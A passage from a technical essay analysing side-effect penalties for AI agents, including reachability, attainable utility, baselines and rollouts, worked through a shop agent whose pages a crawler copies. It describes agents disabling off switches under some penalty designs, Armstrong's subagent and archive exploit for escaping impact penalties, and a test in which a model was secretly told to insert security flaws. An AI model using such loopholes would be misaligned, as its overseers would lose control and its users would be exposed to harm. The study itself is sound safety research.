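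Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, illustrate the same difficulty with a person who has a one in ten chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in the cases where this would have happened, and it should not break the vase itself in the other cases. Both sides of the comparison must therefore use the same chance events. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by fixing the random seed, but the paper leaves open how to do it elsewhere. The paper's proof that the method avoids interference covers only environments without chance, so it does not apply to the crawler. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of states with and without the agent's action, instead of comparing two particular histories. An idle agent would then incur no penalty, but they knew of no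 working method based on the idea.

### Forecasting the copy with inaction rollouts

The usual remedy for late effects is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one forecast from the state after the action and another from the stepwise baseline, and then compares the two. In place of $R(s_t;s)$, the penalty uses an average over the forecast:

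$$\bar R(s_t;s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_{t+k};s)\right]$$

Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing. The rollout's own discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the distant future counts, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The expectation is added here to account for the crawler, because the published implementation assumes that a forecast can unfold in only one way.

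Suppose that the agent has published and the crawler has missed the page, so the state is B. After $k$ idle steps, the page is still uncopied with probability $0.8^k$. The weighted share of the forecast during which no copy exists is

$$u=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(0.8\gamma)^k=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.8\gamma}$$

A and B are fully reachable as long as no copy exists and unreachable afterwards, so $\bar R(B;A)=\bar R(B;B)=u$. C and D stay at 1. In the baseline forecast the agent never publishes, and the reachabilities remain those in row A of the table. The penalty is

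$$\tfrac14\left[(1-u)+\max(0.8-u,\,0)\right]$$

To get the expected cost of publishing, multiply this by 0.8 and add the 0.09 for the case in which the crawler copies the page at once:

| Rollout discount $\gamma$ | Penalty in B | Expected penalty for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.307 |
| 0.99 | 0.426 | 0.431 |
| approaching 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a long enough forecast, the agent is penalized in full for a copy when it publishes, whether or not the crawler has come yet. Suppose a page earns one point and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty, is 3. Without a forecast, the expected penalty is 0.27, so the agent publishes. With a long forecast, it is 1.35, so the agent refuses. But if the model used for the forecast has no crawler in it, the page stays in B throughout and the penalty is 0 at every value of $\gamma$.

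A long forecast can also make the penalty too small when the agent copies the page itself. Suppose that the page is up and uncopied, and the agent sends it to a permanent archive. Without a rollout, the average penalty is 0.4. With a rollout and $\gamma=0.99$, it is only 0.019, because the forecast without the agent's action also ends in a copy soon enough. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same flaw with a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at the wheel, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

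### What the gridworld experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Besides the two reachability measures, they tested attainable utility, which compares how much reward the agent could still collect. They also varied discounting and replaced truncation with the absolute difference, which penalizes gains in reachability as well as losses.

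In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, while the agent earns 50 points for reaching an unrelated goal. This tests whether the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep more states reachable. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. The agent fails by offsetting, which means putting the vase back after collecting the points to return the world to its default course. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. Taking the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table lists what failed.

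| Board | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | relative reachability, attainable utility | none | none |
| Vase | none | discounted unreachability and relative reachability; all versions with the absolute difference | none |
| Box | unreachability | unreachability | unreachability |

Unreachability's pass on Sushi with the starting-state baseline means little, because the agent cannot get back to the starting state whatever it does with the dish. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna called this an artifact of the board in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Unreachability fails on Box for a similar reason. Either way of pushing the box leaves the agent on the wrong side of it, unable to return to the exact starting position, so pushing the box into the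 corner is penalized no more than taking the better route.

Undiscounted measures with truncation passed on Vase with the inaction baseline because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty and had nothing to offset. Under the same settings, publishing a web page would also incur no penalty at first, but the risk that the page will be copied at the next step would still give the agent a reason to take it down.

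Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well on all three boards, as did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. This is good evidence that each choice creates the incentives the researchers describe, but rather weak evidence about copies. The agent was tabular, storing a separate value for each state and action, and it received the full state at every step. A perfect simulator supplied the outcome of doing nothing. For each penalty and board, the researchers also tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which were hidden from the agent. A shop's owner has no such score for tuning $\beta$, especially when nobody can see the damage. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said partially observable environments were among the cases that still needed testing.

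### Does the agent gain by deleting promptly?

The shop's owner wants the agent to take down a wrong price before the crawler arrives. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the penalty gives the agent a strong reason to do so. Suppose the agent discounts later penalties by a factor of 0.99 per step. A copy adds a penalty of 0.45 at every step from then on, which totals $0.45/(1-0.99)=45$ before multiplication by $\beta$. An uncopied page has a one in five chance of being copied if it stays up for one more step, so deleting it now avoids an expected penalty of 9.

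If the crawler has already copied the page, deleting it doesn't improve the score, because C and D score the same. This undervalues deletion, since a page that stays up can mislead more customers even when a copy exists elsewhere. An agent that can't tell B from C will still delete the page if it thinks B is likely enough. How it might estimate that likelihood is a separate problem.

The stepwise baseline with rollouts gives the agent no reason to prevent the delayed effects of an action it has already taken. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain why, using the example of an agent that goes to the shops. The agent has to open the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome,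 so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open and gains nothing by closing it.

The page corresponds to the door and the crawler to the wind. With a long rollout, the agent receives a penalty of 0.45 for publishing, even if it deletes the page one step later and the crawler never visits. With truncation, the deletion is neither penalized nor rewarded. With the absolute difference, the deletion adds another penalty of 0.45, because it makes A and B reachable again when they were forecast to become unreachable.

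Truncation has a drawback, however. Krakovna and colleagues tested a fourth board, where an agent can disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the versions that use the absolute difference.

Rollouts also penalize an agent too heavily when it plans to clean up. Suppose the shop wants a page up for a single step and the agent intends to delete it at the next. The crawler gets one chance to copy the page, so the expected loss is 0.09, but a forecast in which the agent does nothing leaves the page up forever and puts the loss near 0.45. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump by a forecast in which the jumper can't prepare to land. They propose that the forecast follow the agent's actual policy, which would bring the penalty for this page down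 to 0.09 if the agent does delete it.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna under her user name, describes a conflict between two things a designer wants from a baseline. It should penalize the agent for delayed effects, and it should not give the agent an incentive to undo its own task. The stepwise baseline prevents all offsetting, including the kind that would stop a delayed effect, while the inaction baseline allows all of it. Deleting a wrong price is offsetting that the owner wants, but deleting a correct price after collecting the reward for publishing it undoes the task, like putting the vase back on the belt. Reachability cannot distinguish the two deletions, since the crawler copies both pages with the same probability.

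The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to make the distinction. Instead of getting one point for publishing, the agent would earn a reward at every step for which a correct page is up. It would then lose reward by deleting a good page and gain reward by deleting a bad one. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore side effects of the finished state. They add that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

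The first objection applies to the shop. Somebody will almost certainly archive a correct page that stays up, so a reward that keeps it online has to outweigh the penalty for archiving. The owner presumably wants such a reward for a price list, but may want the penalty to outweigh the reward for a page with a customer's address on it. Somebody has to notice this difference before setting the reward.

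Vika offers a fallback for cases where the designer can't rewrite the reward. The inaction baseline could restart from the present state whenever the agent collects a reward, with a rollout then to catch delayed effects. In the shop example, the agent would receive a penalty for the likely copy when it published the page, and the new baseline would include the page. The agent would have no reason to delete a good page, but it would again receive the penalty for a predicted copy before it could prevent one.

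Naiff and Goel favor some short-term offsetting but warn against reversing changes made long ago, because others build on them. An inaction baseline has no such time limit, so even after a year it compares the world with one in which the agent never acted.

Krakovna said on AXRP that the 2019 results had convinced her that the stepwise baseline was better, but that the later work changed her mind. She also said that every existing proposal had drawbacks and that a fully satisfying baseline might not exist. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nonetheless adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for doing nothing. The paper's penalty counts only changes for the worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes comparison with an inactive agent as the typical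 approach to side effects.

### Ten copies cost little more than five

The four-state model has room for only one copy. To see how relative reachability handles several, take an idealized world with $n$ caches. Each cache is empty or full, the agent can fill any of them, and nobody can empty one. There are $2^n$ states, all reachable when every cache is empty. When every cache is full, only the present state remains reachable, and the loss is

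$$\frac{2^n-1}{2^n}=1-2^{-n}$$

If only $k$ of the $n$ caches are full, the agent can still reach $2^{n-k}$ states, and the loss is $1-2^{-k}$ however many caches there are. The loss is 0.5 for one copy, 0.75 for two, about 0.969 for five and about 0.999 for ten, so the second five copies add only about 0.03.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent can break two vases. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both. They want the penalty to rise with each further irreversible effect, and relative reachability meets this requirement, unlike unreachability. But each new effect adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth copy adds less than 0.001, which even a modest task reward would outweigh.

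Each full cache also halves the penalty for other kinds of damage. If the world with the caches also contains a vase, the penalty for breaking it is 0.5 when no copies exist but only $1/64$ when five caches are already full, because most of the states in which the vase is intact were already unreachable. A few harmless copies in an archive can therefore leave an agent with little incentive to avoid other damage. The stepwise baseline does not help, since it gives the same $1/64$.

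Real environments are too large for this calculation. Ten caches have 1,024 states, and each further cache doubles the number. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds. In their 2020 paper, they reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. On a board with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. Using a neural network to estimate the values instead reduced side effects from 3 to about 1 per run, though the results on the small boards were much better.

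For large state spaces, the 2018 and 2019 versions also include a variant that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. The credit is $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the state the agent can reach and the one it was meant to reach. This is risky when copies are hidden, because a designer will probably measure distance by visible features. If D counts as 0.1 away from A because the website looks the same in both, the agent gets a credit of $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$ for reaching D instead of A, and the loss on the clean state shrinks from 1 to 0.095.

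### Weighting the states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a repair for the fact that people care more about some states than others. The designer could multiply each term in the sum by a weight $w_s$, perhaps learned from human feedback. With weights that add up to 1, the penalty for a copied bicycle page becomes

$$w_A(1-0)+w_B(0.8-0)=w_A+0.8\,w_B$$

Equal weights of a quarter give the earlier penalty of 0.45. An owner who cares only about the state with no page and no copy can set $w_A=1$, which raises the penalty to 1. An owner who doesn't mind copies can make both weights small.

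Weights can also remove the saturation, but the weights required are strange. To penalize ten copies twice as much as five in the world with $n$ caches, the designer has to give a weight of $1/n$ to each state in which exactly one cache is empty, and 0 to all the rest. Each full cache then makes exactly one of the weighted states unreachable, so the penalty for $k$ copies is $k/n$. The state with no copies, which is presumably the one people want back, gets no weight. Hardly anyone would give these weights if asked how much they value each state.

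Putting the weights on sets of states is more natural. "Cache 3 is empty" describes half of all states, and the agent can still reach a state in that set if cache 3 is empty now. Giving each of the $n$ sets a weight of $1/n$ again produces a penalty of $k/n$, but requires $n$ judgments instead of $2^n$. Krakovna said on AXRP that reachability can apply to sets as well as to single states, and that the more general approach compares how well the agent can satisfy different reward functions, as attainable utility does. She hoped that describing the world in terms people care about might make separate weights unnecessary, but she wasn't sure.

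Someone has to decide which caches matter. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized according to the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a lot of harmless gas. A penalty of $k/n$ has the same weakness, because it counts a copy in a search engine's cache and a copy in a blackmailer's files equally unless someone weights them differently.

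No choice of weights helps if the model contains only the visible page. The page's two states are always reachable from each other, so every term in the sum is 0 whatever its weight.

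## Do penalties based on attainable utility notice copies held by others?

Relative reachability compares the states an agent can still reach, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares how much reward the agent could still collect if it were given other goals. A hidden copy therefore affects the AUP penalty only if it makes one of those goals easier or harder for the agent to achieve.

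*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers make mistakes when they write reward functions. It describes a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent pursues it, and the designers notice what went wrong and correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment that the corrected goal requires. Since nobody knows the correct goal in advance, the agent tries to stay able to pursue many goals, in the hope that this keeps it able to pursue the correct one.

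### From auxiliary goals to a penalty

Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. The agent doesn't pursue these, but for each one it estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Doing nothing also counts as an action, written $\varnothing$. The penalty adds up the differences:

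$$I(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten would multiply its difference by ten without changing anything in the world. The designer therefore divides by a scaling term, for example the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, $Z(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\,I(s,a)$$

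where $\lambda$ plays the same part as $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. The comparison with doing nothing starts afresh at each step, so this is the stepwise inaction baseline.

The vertical bars make the penalty for a gain as large as the penalty for an equal loss, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off switch. If the designers are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing leaves it unable to collect any reward, whereas disabling the switch leaves it able to collect plenty. If only losses were penalized, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

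Even with gains included, looking only one step ahead is not enough. If the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, doing nothing now hardly reduces what it can attain. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent is switched on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the paper's experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. An inaction rollout again fixes this.

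### Four auxiliary goals for the bicycle page

We can test this on the shop example, with its four states and a crawler that copies a live page with probability 0.2 per step. The calculations are again new and use a discount factor of 0.9 to keep the numbers short. Each auxiliary goal in the table gives one point for each step when its condition holds. For the last goal, suppose half of all copies lead to a complaint that closes the agent's account before its next turn. The agent starts in the clean state.

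| Goal | $Q$ if it publishes | $Q$ if it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page is up | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| The page is down | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| No copy exists | 8.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| The account is open | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |

Under the reward for "no copy exists", an agent that never publishes collects one point per step forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. An agent that publishes gets one point now. With probability 0.8 the crawler misses the page, and the agent can delete it in time and collect the full 10 from the next step on. The value of publishing is therefore $1+0.9\times0.8\times10=8.2$.

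If the designer uses only the first two goals, the penalty for publishing is 1.8, or 0.099 after scaling. All of it comes from the one step the agent needs to put the page up or take it down. After deletion, the agent can attain 9 on the first goal and 10 on the second, as it could on Sunday, so the hidden copy adds nothing to the penalty.

Choosing other goals that depend only on the visible page wouldn't help much. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a limit for rewards between 0 and 1. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the value it can attain from them differs by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ for any reward function. If the model includes only the visible page, $k$ is 1, so the limit is also 1. This guarantees a small penalty for moving a box that the agent can move back, which is appropriate,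 but it also guarantees a small penalty for any action that only looks reversible in the model.

With the third goal, the penalty does reflect the copy. $Q$ is 10 in the clean state and 0 in the deleted-copied state, and the starting-state baseline compares the two directly. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the expected loss when it publishes, but not afterwards. However, an agent that learns this $Q$ from experience needs to receive the reward at every step, so somebody has to tell it whether a copy exists.

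The fourth goal doesn't mention copies, but the copy still changes how well the agent could achieve it, because the agent can lose its account as a result. If the complaint took twenty steps longer, discounting would shrink the difference from 0.9 to about 0.11. The agent's model also has to predict that copies lead to complaints, which the agent may have no way to learn until it loses an account.

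Counting gains penalizes a timely clean-up, as it does with relative reachability. Deleting a page before the crawler comes raises the attainable reward for "no copy exists" from 8.2 to 10, which adds 1.8 to the penalty. Deleting it after the crawler has come adds nothing to the penalty for that goal. With the first three goals, the scaled penalty is higher for the early deletion, which prevents a copy (0.137), than for the late one (0.099).

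### Random goals in gridworlds and SafeLife

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues instead generated goals at random, giving every state a number between 0 and 1 for each of 30 auxiliary functions. They tested the method on five small boards, where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and the researchers deducted 2 for the side effect without showing the agent the deduction.

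AUP achieved the best outcome on all five boards. An ordinary learner caused the side effect on the first three. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed on the off switch and the vase. The researchers also changed one part of AUP at a time: the agent blocked the pallet with the starting-state baseline, put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and disabled the switch when penalized only for losses. They expect that relative reachability would pass every board if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself. All these planning agents had perfect models of their boards, and a version of AUP that learned without a model failed on the off switch.

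Five random functions were enough to protect the crate. For the shop, the result depends on whether the functions assign random numbers to states or to observations. Suppose each function assigns a number to each of the four states, and the agent is very patient. From the clean state, the agent can settle in clean, live-copied or deleted-copied, but it can't stay in live because the crawler eventually comes. The best of three random numbers averages $3/4$. Once a copy exists, only two of those states remain, and the best of two averages $2/3$. The copy therefore lowers the best attainable number by $1/12$ on average, but only the one function in three that ranks clean highest shows any drop. A single function misses the copy with probability $2/3$, and five functions all miss it with probability $(2/3)^5\approx0.13$. If the designer assigns numbers to the two observations instead, the agent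 can reach both before and after the copy, so every function misses it.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved their experiments to SafeLife, a set of much larger puzzles based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The reward does not depend on the green patterns already there, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

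SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one a random number and learn the consequences. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each picture of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP reduced side effects to 28% on the easiest building task, about 75% on a removal task, and 63% on a building task with more green cells, where it also earned less reward. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward. A cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on the removal task and the building task with more green cells, but it earned less reward on both and usually none on the task with random cells.

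These results were impressive for a single goal that nobody had designed, though the researchers could not explain why four or eight goals worked worse. But the auxiliary reward came from pictures of the game. If the shop's owner trained the same kind of network on screenshots of the website, the reward would be the same on Sunday as after Monday's deletion. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had evaluated AUP in partially observable settings, and that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

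### Tasks that somebody might set next

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks offers a less arbitrary way to pick goals. The current task may end after any step, and the agent then receives a new one, such as reaching a particular state. Let $F(i)$ be the probability of task $i$, and let $V_i(s)$ be how well the agent can do on it from state $s$, with slower completion counting for less. In a world without chance events, the agent's bonus at each step is proportional to

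$$\sum_i F(i)\,\min\left(V_i(s_t),\,V_i(s'_t)\right)$$

where $s'_t$ is the baseline. The minimum withholds credit for a task that would have become impossible anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

For any two numbers, $\min(x,y)=y-\max(y-x,0)$. The bonus is therefore the value of the future tasks at the baseline, which the agent can't influence, minus the loss compared with that baseline. If every state is an equally likely task, this loss is relative reachability. If we leave out time discounting and assume the same chance events on both sides, the future tasks in the shop are worth 0.95 in the clean state and 0.5 once a copy exists, so the difference is again 0.45.

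The practical advantage is that an owner can probably say more about next month's tasks than about the value of abstract states. One task might be to launch a new bicycle before rivals learn its price. A copy of an early draft makes that task impossible, so the method would penalize the agent for putting the draft online if its model includes crawlers. But the list contains only tasks that somebody might give the agent, so it omits a customer's wish to keep her address private unless the designer adds it.

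### Harm that leaves the agent's abilities intact

The case for AUP rests on the idea that very different goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. On this view, the size of an impact depends on how much easier or harder it makes goals to achieve, and physical change matters only through that effect.

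An advantage of penalties based on attainable utility is that the designer doesn't need a list of caches. A copy that sits unread in an archive rightly adds little to the penalty, while one that leads to a closed account adds more. This approach also deals with Naiff and Goel's worry about penalizing every rearranged atom, since most rearrangements make no difference to any goal.

Suppose that the page contained a customer's home address instead of a wrong price, and that a man who has been threatening her saved it before the agent deleted the page. She may have to move house. The agent can still publish, delete and answer emails, and nobody closes its account. It can attain the three goals in the table that don't mention copies exactly as well as before, so comparing its ability to attain them with Sunday's gives a difference of zero.

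A defender of AUP could point out that the correct reward function includes the customer's safety, which the agent can no longer secure. But the penalty reflects this loss only if the agent also becomes less able to achieve one of its auxiliary goals. This happened readily in the gridworlds, because the agent and everything it could damage shared a few dozen squares. An agent on the internet can harm people whose affairs have no bearing on anything it might later do, and the experiments provide no evidence that a penalty based on random goals would reflect that harm. A measure based on those people's own interests would not depend on the harm also affecting the agent's auxiliary goals.

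### Effects that the agent sets loose

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could exploit the same gap deliberately. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld in which a robot earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach it. The first robot can also assemble a second robot from parts nearby and program it.

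With the stepwise baseline, the first robot programs the second to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot's task requires. During assembly, the first robot's route to the red button stays the same, so there is no penalty. Afterwards the first robot does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty. The penalty then doesn't limit what the second robot does.

Under an inaction baseline, the second robot lets the first escape the penalty only partially. If the penalty counts gains in ability, the second robot can take a short route past the red button that would bring the first too large a penalty. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second, because being able to order it onto the red button would count among the first robot's own abilities. If the penalty counts losses in ability, this approach fails because the first robot must still be able to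 reach the red button. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which tries to preserve its options.

The second robot doesn't have to be intelligent. Armstrong notes that a rolling boulder would work, and so would a web archive. An agent whose reward depends on how many people read an advertisement could submit the page to an archive that ignores its later requests, then delete the original. Its abilities on the website would be the same as before, and people would go on reading the copy. The shop's agent got into a similar position by accident, since the crawler was already there and didn't need to be programmed.

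Commenters on the post disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that the formula cannot distinguish subagents from people, and that a robust measure would need knowledge of its particular environment, just as people rely on many rules to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their child breaks. Turner replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and called responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement". Experiments in SafeLife support Turner's claim about simple measures for damage to nearby patterns, but they did not test an agent that had something outside itself to act on its behalf.

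Armstrong corrected his treatment of rollouts after another commenter found a mistake in it. If the forecast assumes that the first robot does nothing, and it does nothing, the second robot can't tell the forecast from reality, so it never gets its signal to break free. For the archive, a rollout would similarly have to predict what happens to the copy, and some auxiliary goal would have to depend on what happens to it.

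Turner later proposed penalizing an agent only for becoming better able to pursue its own task. That penalty would stay at zero only if a subagent refrained from the task the agent built it to do. Critics objected that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle. A leaked address that neither helps nor hinders the agent's task would again incur no penalty.

### Adjusting the penalty after observed harm

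Work on AUP has since moved from gridworlds to language models. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, named three limits of the original method. It needs the optimal $Q$ for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. Their method replaces the $Q$-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

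$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda_t\Delta$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful action, so the rate of harm settles near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds $\alpha$ by at most a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the agent observes every loss.

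In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, on average, it was secretly instructed to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch ten times, seeing only four random files from the project each time. Without oversight, the system deployed a flawed patch in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5% for flawed deployments, it deployed flawed patches in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, about half as many as without oversight. Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12%.

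The harm in these tests was never hidden, although other information was. The reviewers couldn't see most of the code, but the researchers knew which patches might contain a flaw because they had asked for the flaws. In a gridworld comparison with ordinary AUP, the agent couldn't see a temperature that controlled how many animals lived on the board, but the program counted the animals in each square the agent entered. The new method earned 70 points and ordinary AUP earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm.

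The shop benefits from being free to use any overseer, because an overseer could estimate how likely other systems are to copy a page. The penalty would then account for hidden copies before the page is published, without anyone having to find them. The default action is harder to get right, because doing nothing is harmless before the page goes up but afterwards gives the crawler another chance to copy it.

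Overman and Bayati also allow for losses that are discovered late, as long as the delay has an upper limit. A delay of $D$ actions adds at most $D/(t+1)$ to the bound. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, that delay is 72,000 actions, and the extra term would fall below 0.01 only after nearly twenty years.

Losses that nobody ever discovers are worse. The paper's result for noisy reports assumes that the errors average out to zero, but an undiscovered copy always lowers the reported loss. Without that assumption, the bound grows by the size of the largest possible error, which is 1 here, so it permits any rate of harm. Suppose a crawler copies one published page in five and the owner hears about one copy in ten. The reported loss rate is 2%, under the 5% target, while the true rate is 20%. The weight $\lambda$ then drifts to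 zero, and the agent keeps publishing as if it had no overseers.

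## Which copies should count as impact, and for whom?

If a designer tries to make a penalty cover every copy by describing the world in ever more detail, eventually no action counts as reversible. When the shop's agent deletes the bicycle page, the server's log still lists the requests that published and deleted it, the agent keeps its own record of both steps, and the disk holds a slightly different magnetic pattern. Hardly anyone cares about these traces, but they may last as long as a copy in a stranger's database.

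Counting every copy would make a reachability penalty useless. Suppose the state includes a permanent log of every action. Once the agent has published a page or corrected a comma, it can never reach a state in which the log shows "did nothing" for that step. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability counts the same states as lost in both cases, so the agent receives no larger penalty for publishing a customer's home address than for correcting a comma.

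The wiki page *low impact*, about agents designed to change as little as possible, warns that this failure might not show up in training, while the agent has a simple model in which most actions affect only a few things. It could appear later, when the agent learns that everything it does affects everything else. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer may not be able to keep the description coarse, because an advanced agent might change it to make better predictions.

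Measuring impact in too much detail can also obscure the effects that matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an agent's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

### A world in which the agent never came on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed several ways of choosing which changes count. As in the later proposals, their agent maximizes $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task goal, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. The baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in switching the agent on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine a start signal traveling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The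 agent compares the future it expects given $X$, the event that the signal gets through, with the future it expects given $\neg X$, the event that it doesn't.

Comparing expectations leaves out effects that nobody could have predicted. In the paper's example, the agent gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's change of mood decides a close election. The agent had no reason to expect that apricots would help either candidate, so this effect is left out even though it matters a great deal. Copying by a crawler is not left out, because anyone can predict that a published page is more likely to end up in the crawler's database than an unpublished one, even without knowing in which hour the crawler will come. After three hours online, the probability of a copy is 0.488 given $X$.

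It is 0 given $\neg X$ only if nobody else would have published the page. Without the agent, an employee might have typed in the same wrong price from the same faulty list, and the crawler would have copied that. Armstrong and Levinstein see a similar problem with their wire, since people whose agent failed to start would probably try again. The *low impact* page describes two agents that would each finish the job if the other stopped. Each can then conclude that it makes almost no difference, even though together they make a large one. Two agents that both send a page to an archive could each reach the same conclusion about the archived copy.

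The paper's first measure describes the world by billions of coarse variables. Its examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values that these variables take in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R=\max_w\left|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\right|$$

The agent only needs to estimate the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an agent could not seize control of the world without disturbing at least some of these variables. A crawled page disturbs none of the example variables, so it counts as impact only if the designer adds one such as "the crawler's database contains this price", which on its own gives $R=0.488$.

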